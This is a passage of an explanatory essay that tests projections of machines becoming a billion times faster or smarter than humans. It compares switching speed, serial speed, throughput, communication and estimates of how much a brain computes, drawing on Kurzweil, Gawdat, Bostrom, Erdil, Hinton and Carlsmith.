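# Will machines compute a billion times faster than people? How to check the projections, and what quantum computing adds

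## What the billion-fold projections say

The billion-fold claim is that machines will exceed humans by a factor of about a billion in speed, computing capacity or intelligence, usually by a date in the 2040s. Futurists have made versions of it since at least 2005. The best-known version comes from Mo Gawdat, an engineer and former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. It appears on the web page for *Scary Smart*, his 2021 book on artificial intelligence (AI): "By 2049 AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans."

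In a passage of the book quoted in *Ex-Google Exec* (Duke, 2021), Gawdat illustrates the number by writing that, next to such a machine, your intelligence will be "comparable to the intelligence of a fly in comparison to Einstein". The comparison doesn't match the figure. A fruit fly has roughly 140,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, a ratio of some 600,000. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but by that measure a billion-fold gap is more than a thousand times wider than the one between Einstein and the fly.

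The number spread quickly. The Montreal newspaper La Presse put it in a headline in January 2022, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied in *Superintelligence* that such predictions have no scientific basis. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Book review scary smart by Mo Gawdat* repeated the phrase and put the event in the middle of the century. Pan Macmillan's page for the paperback, *Scary Smart*, has much the same blurb but omits the sentence about 2049.

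Gawdat does not state the projection consistently. In Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, a 2023 podcast interview, he gave the date as 2045 and said the book predicted this. Walker & Dunlop's *Scary Smart*, a summary of a webcast about the book, also gives 2045. He told Hugo Rifkind of The Times that AI would magnify humanity "a millionfold. A billionfold", figures that differ by a factor of a thousand. According to Nordic Business Forum's *Mo Gawdat*, a summary of his 2023 keynote, governments will be unable to regulate something "ten times, or a billion times, smarter than us". In an interview with Thought Economics, he put human intelligence at 1% of that of the machines, a factor of a hundred.

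In the interviews, "a billion" is probably a figure of speech meaning "too much to grasp". But the line on the web page gives a number and a year, and people repeat it as a forecast, so it is worth checking as one. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, Gawdat's newest book, *Alive* (2026), argues instead that the problem lies in the values of the people who wield AI's power.

### A billion times what?

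The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the first of these projections in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He projected how much computation the world would buy and concluded that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. By 2024, when he published a sequel, he was speaking of expanding intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045.

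Kurzweil also uses the word "intelligence", but he and Gawdat mean different things by it. Gawdat means how clever the machines are compared with "humans" or "us". Kurzweil means total computing capacity, added up over very many machines, and he has not always said it belongs to the same group. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), the intelligence of the whole "human machine civilization" grows a billionfold by 2045.

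A headline such as "a billion times human intelligence" could compare all the world's machines with one human brain or with all human brains together. About eight billion people are alive, so the second claim implies about eight billion times more computing than the first. If the machines together did a billion times the computing of one brain, they would equal a billion people, or an eighth of the present population, and humanity as a whole would still compute more.

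Another difficulty with Gawdat's version is that intelligence has no unit. "We don't really know what intelligence is," he told Thought Economics, adding that we know only how it appears, in grasping complex concepts, solving problems and planning. When he needs a number, he uses IQ. On Diary of a CEO he gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155 and Einstein 160, said that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than its predecessor, and reasoned that another tenfold step would produce an IQ of 1,600. Speaking to investors that May, Gawdat (2023) cited "some assumptions" that GPT-4 already had an IQ of 1,600 (*From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness*).

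IQ scores can't be meaningfully multiplied, because they rank people against one another. The average is 100, and every 15 points is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A score of 160 is four standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 30,000 would be expected to reach. A score of 1,600 would be a hundred standard deviations above average, where there is nobody to rank against, so the number has no meaning. Einstein's 160 is also a guess, since nobody has found a test result for him. Multiplying IQ quickly gives absurd results, which makes the mistake easy to spot. Duke, for example, takes the billion at face value and arrives at a machine with "perhaps a 190-billion IQ".

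So anyone checking the claim first has to restate it as something measurable, and nearly everything measurable here is a rate of computing.

### The units

An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as adding two numbers. Engineers rate AI hardware in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine performs each second. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^9 is a one followed by nine zeros, or a billion, and 10^15 is a million billion. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude, so a billion-fold gap is nine orders of magnitude.

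A chip's clock rate is the number of basic steps it takes each second, now a few billion. On a very simple chip, the FLOP/s would be about the same as the clock rate, but on an AI chip it is far higher because thousands of small calculating units work side by side and each may complete several operations per step. A chip that takes two billion steps a second and delivers 10^15 FLOP/s does half a million operations in each step.

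People who get a billion-fold claim wrong very often confuse serial speed with throughput. Serial speed is how fast steps that must follow one another can run, which determines how soon one line of thought finishes. Throughput is the total work done per second by all the parts working at once, however long each task takes.

Suppose one fast cook makes an omelette in a minute, while a thousand slow cooks take ten minutes each. Together, the slow cooks make a hundred omelettes a minute, so their kitchen has a hundred times the fast cook's throughput but a tenth of the serial speed. The slow kitchen is better for a wedding. A single guest would still wait ten minutes there, even if it had a million cooks, because the eggs must be beaten before the omelette can be folded.

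Adding chips raises throughput more or less without limit, as long as someone pays for them, but does much less for serial speed. Similarly, adding cooks to a kitchen produces more meals but does much less to speed up each cook. If an article divides the FLOP/s of a data centre by some figure for a brain and concludes that AI will "think" that many times faster, the writer has mistaken throughput for serial speed.

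Serial speed and throughput also differ for language models. An ordinary model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second in a single answer, while throughput is the number per second that a company serves to all its customers. Throughput can grow a thousandfold without any one customer getting an answer sooner.

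According to Shortform's summary of Gawdat's book, quantum computers make it possible for AI to become billions of times smarter than people. These computers work on qubits, the units of quantum information, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them.

### Thirty doublings

Both Gawdat and Kurzweil rely on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Doubling is the easiest case to follow. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, near enough a thousand. Twenty make about a million and thirty about 1.07 billion. A billion-fold lead is thus thirty doublings away from parity, the point at which machine and human are level. (For any other factor, take its number of orders of magnitude and multiply by 3.32.)

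A billion-fold increase is about thirty doublings, so any projection of this kind implies a doubling time. Suppose machines matched people in 2021, when *Scary Smart* came out, and were to be a billion times ahead in 2049. That would require a doubling about every 11 months, without a pause, for 28 years. If the end date were 2045, the doubling time would be under 10 months.

Parity in 2021 is a generous assumption, since Gawdat puts it later. In Duke's account of the projection, AI passes human intellect in 2029 and reaches the billion-fold lead twenty years later. In his 2023 speech, Gawdat expected a machine smarter than humans "by 2025 at the latest", which also leaves twenty years before his other date, 2045. Thirty doublings in twenty years means one every eight months.

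How much hangs on the pace is clearer from a few cases worked through to 2049:

| Doubling time | Lead in 2049 if level in 2021 | Lead in 2049 if level in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 trillion | 1 billion |
| 11¼ months | 1 billion | 2.6 million |
| 12 months | 270 million | 1 million |
| 18 months | 420,000 | 10,000 |
| 24 months | 16,000 | 1,000 |

Gawdat told Thought Economics that the power of AI is doubling "again every year", and according to Nordic Business Forum's summary of his keynote, computing power has doubled every 12 to 18 months since 1967. Annual doubling from parity in 2021 gives machines a lead of 270 million by 2049 and a billion two years later, which is close enough for a forecast of this sort. The billion figure may come from this calculation, since doubling yearly for three decades gives about a billion, but this is a guess. If doubling takes 18 months, the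 other end of his range, the lead after the same 28 years is 420,000. If machines draw level only in 2029, even annual doubling gives them a lead of a million by 2049. Lengthening the doubling time by six months or starting eight years later lowers the result by between two and four orders of magnitude.

His remark that GPT-4 was ten times smarter than the model before it, after "a matter of months", fits none of these. Nine tenfold steps make a billion, so at one step a year from 2023, the billion would arrive in 2032. That is 13 years before his date of 2045, too large a gap for both the rate and the date to have come from calculations.

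An exponential curve also implies figures for the years before its endpoint, and these are easier to test. If machines were level with people in 2021 and will be a billion times ahead in 2049, they should be about 40 times ahead in 2026 and 1,600 times ahead in 2031. Anyone who holds that version should be able to name the measure on which machines are 40 times ahead now. In the version with parity in 2029 and a doubling every eight months, machines in 2026 are at about a twentieth of the human level. Both versions reach a billion in 2049, but their figures for 2026 differ by a factor of roughly 900.

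None of this arithmetic depends on what is doubling. It works equally well for FLOP/s, for tokens, or for computing power per dollar, and those have not grown at the same pace. Nor does it settle where the starting line is. If machines begin a thousand times below the human level instead of level with it, they need ten more doublings, which at one a year is another decade. A check of a billion-fold claim therefore has to answer these questions, in this order:

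1. What does the claim compare, and with whom: one person, or everyone alive?
2. How much does a human brain do, measured in the same unit?
3. How much do machines do now?
4. At the pace of the hardware trend, when would the lead reach a billion?
5. Is there enough energy for that, and do the laws of physics allow it?
6. Which problems does a quantum computer speed up, and is AI among them?
7. How much more able does the extra speed make the machine?

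## Choosing what to compare: switching speed, time per thought, total work or communication

The most familiar comparison is between a nerve cell, or neuron, and a chip. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that neurons signal at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz). That makes the chip about ten million times faster. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

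Clock rates have barely risen since 2014, so the ratio still holds and isn't approaching a billion. A ratio of a billion would take a 200 GHz chip, and hobbyists who cool their processors with liquid nitrogen or helium have reached about 9 GHz.

Bostrom also compared signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light in an optical link travels at up to 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times faster. He then asked how big a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and come back within a hundredth of a second. With nerves, the answer is about a tenth of a cubic metre. With optical links, it is the size of a dwarf planet, a volume eighteen orders of magnitude, or a billion billion times, larger. This ratio reflects the same difference in signal speed, but is much larger because converting distance to volume cubes it.

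The same passage also compares total computing power. Neurons are so slow that anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, but the brain compensates by running billions of neurons in parallel. Bostrom judged that its total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. So in 2014, computers switched ten million times faster than neurons, but the best of them roughly matched the brain in total work.

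### Ten thousand times faster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, tried to get from switching speed to speed of thought in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their calculation has three steps:

1. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second.
2. Suppose it takes 1,000 of those operations to do the work of one neural spike. The machine then gets through a million spikes' worth of work a second.
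3. An unusually fast neuron spikes about 100 times a second. A million divided by 100 is 10,000.

They conclude that a machine built from present-day hardware could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in 53 minutes. They chose the allowance of 1,000 to look generous, and nobody has measured it. Even if it is right, the resulting speedup is 100,000 times smaller than a billion.

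Some readers called the passage an egregious error. Ege Erdil had made the main objection before the book came out, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). The article follows a language model's work through an A100, an Nvidia AI chip with a 1.41 GHz clock. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model's work is mostly matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies grids of numbers together. Counting all the delays, the A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles, for any matrix multiplication. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

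A typical large model in early 2024 had around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications that had to run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, though companies have since built faster systems. In those 20 milliseconds the chip's clock ticks 28 million times, while a neuron at Bostrom's top speed fires four times. The chip needs so many cycles to produce one token that they use up almost all of its lead of seven orders of magnitude.

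Erdil preferred to compare total work. By a common estimate, a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, about as much as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. Producing a token took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so that much computing power could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

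That goes too far, I think it is fair to say, on Erdil's own numbers.

Enough capacity for 10,000 tokens a second is a measure of throughput, not of serial speed. If a brain manages about a hundred sequential steps a second, as Bostrom estimated, then 200 steps would take it two seconds. The A100 took a hundredth of that time. The factor of 100 is rough because the steps differ in size, but the A100's lead in serial speed is real, and comparing total work doesn't show it.

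Josh You disputed the book's allowance of 1,000 transistor operations per neuron spike. He thought a spike would take well over 1,000 and would not rule out billions. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which other cells signal to it, and even a low estimate counts one floating-point operation per synapse each time the neuron fires. Each floating-point operation in turn takes many transistor switches.

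A commenter, Max H, replied that the 1,000 should mean clock cycles in sequence, however many transistors switch during each one. Suppose a neuron only has to weight 1,000 inputs and add them up. A chip with enough parallel circuits can do all the multiplications at once, in about eight cycles. Adding the results in pairs takes ten rounds, because ten halvings bring 1,000 down to one. If each round also takes eight cycles, the whole spike takes about 88 cycles, well under the 1,000 allowed. Real neurons may need a longer sequence of steps, but extra work done in parallel doesn't lengthen the sequence.

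To run one brain 10,000 times faster, the hardware has to do 10,000 times a brain's total work in the same time, which on the usual estimate means 10,000 H100s. The same chips could instead run 10,000 minds at ordinary speed, though nobody knows how to run even one. Running one brain that fast would also require the chips to pass results to one another much faster than the delays in Erdil's account allow, so it would need a different kind of machine.

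An engineer who works on AI chips sketched such a machine in the discussion under Erdil's post. It would have a separate multiplying circuit for each of the 175 billion weights (connection strengths) in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or about 310,000 times as many circuits as an H100 has. The engineer first estimated its speed at one to two million times the brain's, but later allowed ten clock cycles for each layer, which lowers the estimate to about 175,000 times at the H100's clock rate. The reply was that the idea was speculative, since later layers have to wait for earlier ones and signals need time to cross so much silicon. The engineer also didn't expect anyone to build it, because slower machines shared by many customers earn more from the same chips.

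Max H's second argument compares power density. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, or 100,000 times the brain's roughly 0.01. Elsewhere Max H gave a ratio of 10,000, and the assumed thickness alone could account for the difference. Max H argued that engineers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, so a brain's computation moved into silicon would have a lot of room to speed up. But a chip may also use more energy on each operation. By Erdil's figures, an H100 draws 700 watts to do what a brain does on 20, or 35 times as much. Dividing 100,000 by 35 gives the chip about 3,000 times as much computing per cubic centimetre as the brain.

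At least one reader who had called the book's claim false withdrew the objection after reading these replies. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Erdil described the machines that existed, whose clock rate is a very poor guide to how long they take to answer. Max H made a reasonable case that nothing about neurons rules out a machine thousands of times faster. Neither argument shows that human-quality thinking can run on such a machine, and the 10,000 figure depends on that.

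### Time per thought

A more direct method is to give a person and a machine the same task and time them. The result depends heavily on the task. One participant in the discussion under Erdil's post reckoned that a person typing quickly writes about one word a second, while a model producing 50 tokens a second writes perhaps 20. For multiplying 32-bit integers, which have up to ten digits, the same participant estimated that machines are faster by ten orders of magnitude or more. Machines have therefore been over a billion times faster than people at arithmetic for decades.

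Comparing speeds only makes sense when the results are equally good. A language model with fewer layers produces tokens faster but writes worse, and generating random tokens would be faster still. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. They examined positions much faster than any human but took longer to find a move as good as a grandmaster's.

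People are better than machines at some tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies learn language faster and more efficiently than language models do. A child may have heard around 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

### Hinton's billions

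Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compares how fast people and machines communicate. He told the podcast Diary of a CEO in June 2025 that digital minds are "billions of times better than us at sharing information". In The Singju Post's transcript, he reasons that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second in conversation, while copies of a neural network exchange trillions.

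The copies do this by sharing changes to their weights. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one artificial neuron influences another, and the copies learn by adjusting their weights. Suppose two copies start with the same weight, 2.4, and read different parts of the internet. One copy then calculates that the weight should rise by 0.10, and the other that it should fall by 0.04. The average change is +0.03, so both copies move to 2.43. When they do this for a trillion weights, each copy learns something from pages that only the other one read. The copies also remain identical, so they can repeat the process.

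People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless in another's. In his 2023 abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes the alternative, in which the learner has to imitate the teacher's output, and adds that "education is a slow and painful process".

Hinton's figure for the advantage varies. The abstract on University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, for a talk he gave the same month as the podcast, gives "millions of times more efficient". His podcast figures give more than billions, since a trillion bits a second divided by 10 for conversation is 100 billion. The missing figure is how often the copies share. In 2026 he said, in a clip from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections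 exchange on the order of a trillion bits, but he gave no time. Sharing once a second would be 100 billion times faster than conversation, once a minute 1.7 billion times, and once an hour 28 million times. Hinton may not have had this calculation in mind, but "millions" and "billions" are both defensible, depending on the interval.

Sharing of this kind also needs copies of the same model. Bostrom made that point in 2014, when he imagined a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour and warned that this would not work between every pair of machine minds. That restriction may be loosening, although translating between two models' representations is still some way from averaging their weights. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, Trask (2026) describes new work by Cheng and colleagues in which different language models represent things so similarly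 that a simple rotation and rescaling relates one model's representations to another's.

However large the factor is, it measures communication, and an exchange doesn't change how long each copy takes per token. Sending a trillion bits also doesn't mean learning a trillion bits, because most of the message consists of tiny adjustments, many of which duplicate those from other copies. Hinton himself estimates that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, which is about six orders of magnitude less than an advantage of billions in sharing.

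Conversation may also be the wrong comparison. Copies that constantly average their weights are arguably one learner spread over many machines, in which case the fair comparison is with traffic inside a single brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, an older study, estimates that traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. On several assumptions, it puts the brain at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, ahead of the supercomputers of the time by less than a factor of ten.

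### The measures side by side

The ratios so far, with the machine's lead over one person unless the table gives the lead to people:

| Measure | Person | Machine | Ratio | What the ratio means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | 200 Hz | 2 GHz | 10 million | How often the smallest part can change state |
| Signal speed | 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million | How soon distant parts can affect each other |
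| Possible serial speed | 100 spikes a second | 1 million spike-equivalents a second | 10,000 | How fast one line of thought might run on hardware nobody has built |
| Writing speed, early 2024 | 1 word a second | 20 words a second | 20 | How soon a text is finished, whatever its quality |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | minutes each | billions a second | over 10 billion | How fast a machine does arithmetic |
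| Total work, one H100 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | about 1 | How much computing goes on at once |
| Internal communication (older estimate) | about 10^14 TEPS | somewhat less | people ahead, by under 10 | How much traffic the parts exchange |
| Sharing what was learned | 10 bits a second | a trillion bits, at intervals | 28 million to 100 billion | How fast copies of one model pool their changes |
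| Data needed to learn language | 100 million words | 10 trillion tokens | people ahead, by 100,000 | How much a learner gets out of each word |

The usual mistake is to take a ratio from one row and use it in another. For example, someone hears that AI is billions of times better at sharing information and repeats that it thinks billions of times faster. Converting the ratio back into time exposes the error. If a model thought a billion times faster than a person, the 20 milliseconds it spent on one token in 2024 would equal 231 days of human thought. Chatbots' answers clearly don't reflect that much thought per token. Bostrom's ten million fails as a speed of thought too, because it would put more than two days of human thought into every token.

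Multiplying rows together is worse, because it can count the same advantage twice. Multiplying the 10-million-fold advantage in switching speed by the 100-billion-fold advantage in sharing gives 10^18, but the copies can share so quickly partly because their switches are fast.

Total work is the easiest comparison to check, because manufacturers publish FLOP/s. A billion-fold lead over one person would mean 10^24 FLOP/s, or a billion H100s. Erdil calculated that machines would need 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s just to match everyone alive. These figures are all based on an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a single brain, so if that estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, they are too.

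## Estimating how much a human brain computes

Comparisons of total work usually put one brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip maker can state a chip's rate because its engineers built the chip to do floating-point arithmetic. A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so estimates of its FLOP/s are estimates of how much arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to perform as well as a brain, if someone had written the right program.

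The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed the main ways of estimating the brain's computing power for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would be enough to do the work of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, an estimate for the brain gives an amount of computing that should be enough but may be well above the minimum. Someone with that much hardware would still need the right program.

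### Counting synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how often a spike reaches each one, and how many operations it takes to simulate the spike's effect there. The low and high values below are Carlsmith's, and the middle values are halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
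| Spikes reaching each one per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

Neurons can fire 200 times a second, but on average they fire far less often because every spike uses energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body does.

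The low value of one operation per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high value of 100 allows for more complicated behaviour. One published model uses 40 operations to calculate how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and the other 60 are margin.

Kurzweil did a similar multiplication with a much higher firing rate. In 1999 he assumed 100 trillion synapses, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 a second. In *The Singularity Is Near* he again reached about 10^16, by assuming that a synapse needs five milliseconds to reset and so can carry at most 200 signals a second. Both estimates assume that every synapse works at its maximum rate all the time. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same 100 trillion synapses would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second. Kurzweil's total is still within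 a factor of about 20 of the middle column, but only because Carlsmith allows for more synapses and more operations per spike.

Kurzweil has also used other figures. He estimated that a simulation good enough to copy someone's personality would need 10^19 calculations per second, assuming 1,000 calculations per spike. In 2012, he got 10^14 by starting from the number of "pattern recognizers" he thought the cortex contained. These two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, so "Kurzweil's estimate" is ambiguous unless the figure is given.

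Counting parts can give a badly wrong estimate when nobody knows what the parts do. Carlsmith tested the method on Nvidia's V100 chip, whose speed is known. The chip has 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion steps a second, so counting one operation per transistor per step gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the count is 200,000 times too high. A count of synapses could be too high for the same reason. It could also be too low, because if a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the total would start at 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s.

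### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started instead from a piece of nervous tissue whose job people understand fairly well: the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. His argument has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on edges or movement in its own small patch of the image.
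2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second. A million patches times 100 instructions times ten images makes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should need about 10^14 instructions a second.

Later research suggests that the second step underestimates the computation required. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Two research teams have trained neural networks to predict a retina's spikes. Carlsmith scaled those networks up to a whole retina and got 10^13 FLOP/s for one and 10^14 for the other, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The networks may be doing more computation than they need to, since predicting the spikes is harder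 than finding edges.

The fourth step depends on what "as large" means. Moravec compared volume and weight, and argued that counting neurons would mislead because those in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies how to emulate a brain on a computer, replied that the two tissues differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair guide, and preferred to count neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, while another estimate is 0.4 grams.

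Carlsmith's results range from 10^12 to 10^20 across all combinations of retina model and scaling factor. He gives them less weight than the synapse count, which seems right. Moravec's 10^14 falls within the range from counting synapses, but this agreement doesn't confirm much, because the retina method could have produced almost any number across eight orders of magnitude.

### Simulating the neurons

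A third approach is to estimate the computation needed to simulate neurons directly. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulation includes. The simplest standard models add up a neuron's inputs and make it fire when the total reaches a threshold. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model also calculates the electric currents through the cell's membrane. The most detailed simulations include the cell's molecules.

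The table compares several of the computing requirements in Carlsmith's review with the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The last column divides each requirement by that speed, so it assumes that moving data never slows the machine.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s to keep pace with a whole brain | Fugaku's time for one second of brain activity |
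|---|---|---|
| Neurons that add up inputs and fire at a threshold | 10^15 | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10^17 | a quarter of a second |
| A deep neural network in place of each neuron | 10^21 | 42 minutes |
| The chemistry of the cells | 10^25 | 290 days |
| Molecules | 4 × 10^29 | 32,000 years |

The deep-network row comes from a 2020 experiment in which researchers trained a seven-layer network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Running the network takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, and the brain has about 10^11 neurons.

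Real simulations are slower than this arithmetic suggests because they run short of other resources, such as memory, before they run short of computing power. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a brain-scale simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store every synapse's strength, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. A 2009 study of cortical simulation estimated that keeping pace with a human brain would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, which even Fugaku couldn't supply.

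A slow simulation of the brain doesn't prove that the brain computes an enormous amount, because simulating a system's parts can take far more computation than the system itself does. Carlsmith mentions an attempt to simulate the 6502, a microprocessor with a clock rate of about a million steps a second, transistor by transistor. The computer running the simulation had a clock a thousand times faster than the 6502's, but the simulated chip ran a thousand times slower than the real one.

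Nobody knows how much detail matters, though simple models do better than one might expect. In laboratory tests on pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex, such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes. Partly for that reason, Carlsmith thinks that using Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every neuron would add more detail than necessary. Attendees at a workshop on brain emulation were less optimistic. In an informal poll, most put the requirement between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, although they were thinking of copying a brain, which may take more computation than matching its abilities.

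Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 is plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. AI Impacts instead estimated how much communication happens inside the brain. Converting that to computation at the ratio usual in computers gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, around the top of Carlsmith's plausible range. Carlsmith warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards low figures. He was also struck by how uncertain the basic facts were. For years, textbooks said that the brain had ten glia, or supporting cells, for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

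### Ten bits a second

FLOP/s describe the work inside a brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, instead measured how much information a person's behaviour carries, in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and they count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of a keyboard, where pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't.

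An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The same typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

Finger movement may limit these rates. To separate thinking from moving, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In a record solve in 2023, Tommy Cherry studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 2^65, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Dividing by 5.5 seconds gives 11.8 bits a second.

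Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. Another memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so that is 17.7 bits a second. Professional StarCraft players reach about 10 bits a second despite their very fast fingers, because they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist does (The New York Times, 2024).

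The figure of 10 bits a second is rounded. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. The senses take in far more. One cone, a light-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this total to a billion and divide by 10, which makes the input 100 million times the output. They call this ratio the "sifting number" and say that nobody has explained it.

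They attribute much of the gap to the difference between parallel and serial work. The retina sends a million signals in parallel, but people pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people had a thousand parallel thoughts, though it would still be a factor of about 100,000.

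Zheng and Meister argue that people only seem to take in far more than 10 bits a second. They say much of the detail we think we see is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and we look at whatever we want to check. They also discuss an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have absorbed about 10 bits per building, or about 4 bits a second.

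Critics have a stronger case when it comes to movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. With those included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate", though he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and has a commercial interest in a high figure, notes that if 10 to 50 bits a second is right, people's minds choose among far fewer actions than their bodies could perform. The disagreement is mostly about what to count, because ten bits a second is a good estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices but a poor estimate of everything the nervous system does to keep the body upright.

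These bit rates don't conflict with the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, because a system can do a lot of computing for each bit it outputs. A language model, for example, does 10^11 operations or more to produce a token that carries only a few bits. But writers can easily reach a huge ratio with bit rates, because the result depends on which human rate they compare with the machine's. A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits a second, which is 26 million times a typist's rate but about a quarter of the billion bits a second arriving from the senses.

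A fairer test compares a machine's deliberate output with a person's. A language model writing 20 words a second, a reasonable speed for early 2024, produces about 100 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, ten times as much as the typist. To be a billion times faster than the typist, it would have to write two billion words a second in a single answer.

### Carrying the range into a ratio

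Any ratio of machine to brain computation is at least as uncertain as the estimate for the brain, even if the machine's speed is known precisely. A data centre with 100,000 H100s delivers about 10^20 FLOP/s in total.

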